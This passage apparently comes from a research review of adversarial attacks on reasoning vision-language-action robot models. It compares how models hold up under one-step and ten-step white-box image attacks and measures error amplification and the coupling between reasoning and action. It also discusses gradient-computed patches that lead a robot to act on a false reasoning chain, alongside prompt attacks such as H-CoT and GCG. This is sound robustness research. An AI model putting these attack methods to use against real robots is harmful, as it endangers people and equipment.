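| One-step white-box attack | 83.5% | 55.8% | 65.2% (computed on DeepThinkVLA) |
| Ten-step white-box attack | 18.2% | 49.8% | 0.0% |

Under the ten-step attack, one of the reasoning models did best and the other did worst. The model without reasoning held up best against the one-step attack. So a reasoning step doesn't reliably help or hurt a robot that is shown an altered image. The study has only one model of each kind, and the models also differ in size, training and action decoder, so the paper treats its results as facts about these three models and not about three kinds of reasoning.

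RD-VLA's collapse raises the question of whether errors grow as reasoning continues, as they did in ShadowCoT. The researchers measured how strongly the model amplifies a change in the image:

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert a_{\text{attacked}} - a_{\text{clean}} \rVert}{\varepsilon}$$

Here ε is the largest change to any pixel, and the numerator is how far the action moved. Going from 8 rounds of reasoning to 12 raised ρ only from 48.70 to 48.96. It would have doubled if each round had enlarged the error by 19%, as an initial estimate implied. The paper concludes that the fragility is built into the model and does not accumulate from round to round.

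That conclusion may be too strong. The attack had already reduced success to zero at both 8 and 12 rounds. In a related measurement, doubling ε increased the average change in the action only from 1.51 to 1.54. The robot's output may already have been about as wrong as it could get, so extra rounds might not have been able to make it worse. A much weaker attack would be a better test.

### Do the chain and the action change together?

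DeepThinkVLA's reasoning is readable, so the researchers could compare changes in the reasoning with changes in the action. Under the one-step attack, larger changes in the reasoning tended to accompany larger changes in the action. The correlation was *r* = 0.44 over 3,000 episodes, which means that one change statistically accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the other.

This is weak evidence of coupling, because the altered image could have changed both directly. The paper acknowledges that the correlation doesn't establish causation.

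A corrupted camera image can affect a driving model's reasoning and its planned path separately, so the two may change together even if neither causes the other. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) added noise, fog and extreme lighting to the camera images of Alpamayo R1 in 1,996 driving scenes. The planned path moved 5.3 times as far when the written explanation also changed as when it stayed the same, and the correlation across individual samples was 0.53. They describe the link as correlational. When Teymoorianfard and colleagues instead corrupted the typed prompt of Alpamayo models, changes in the reasoning and the path were only weakly correlated. A corrupted prompt leaves the images unchanged, and a driving model can plan much of its path from them.

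Switching the reasoning off is a more direct test. When DeepThinkVLA reasoned, it succeeded 93.0% of the time on unaltered images and 92.7% under heavy noise. With an empty reasoning chain, it succeeded 92.7% and 91.2% of the time. These differences are too small to distinguish from chance, so the reasoning did not explain the model's resistance to noise, which probably comes from its backbone.

The test is much less informative about attacks. Random noise barely harmed DeepThinkVLA, so there was almost no damage for the chain to cause or prevent. Running the ten-step attack with the reasoning switched off would have been a better test. If the success rate had stayed near 50%, that would mean the attack acted mainly on the action step, and if it had risen, that would mean some of the damage came through the chain.

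The result may not apply to other robots either. Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that suppressing Alpamayo R1's explanation increased the error in its path under every condition. On unaltered images, the error rose from 2.01 to 2.31 meters. However, *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports that removing the reasoning barely changed the paths of two driving models.

### How this bears on prompt attacks

*TRAP*'s patches work because a program computes them from the gradients of the model under attack, or of a closely related model. Unlike attacks such as Preemptive Answer or H-CoT, they contain no false answer, planted step or argument. A successful patch shows that a robot can be led to draw a false box or path and will then act on it. Text models have the same weakness when they continue from a false step. But the patch doesn't show that any wording could lead the robot to draw the false box.

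The patch could be called adapted transfer only in a loose sense. Its chain loss makes the attacker's chosen tokens more likely, as GCG does with computed text, but computing an input from gradients is a general way to attack neural networks, including those that don't reason. If that counted as transfer, nearly every white-box attack on a robot would count, and the term would no longer distinguish attacks on reasoning from other attacks.

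Unlike text in the instruction, a patch also changes the picture that the action step receives. For MolmoAct, this seems to have helped the false chain determine the robot's actions. A prompt attack would leave the picture clean, as in the shuffling experiment, so that experiment may be a better guide to what such an attack could achieve. On that evidence, a prompt attack that got MolmoAct or InstructVLA to generate a false chain might often just stop the robot from working, unless the text also pushed the action step in the same direction as the chain.
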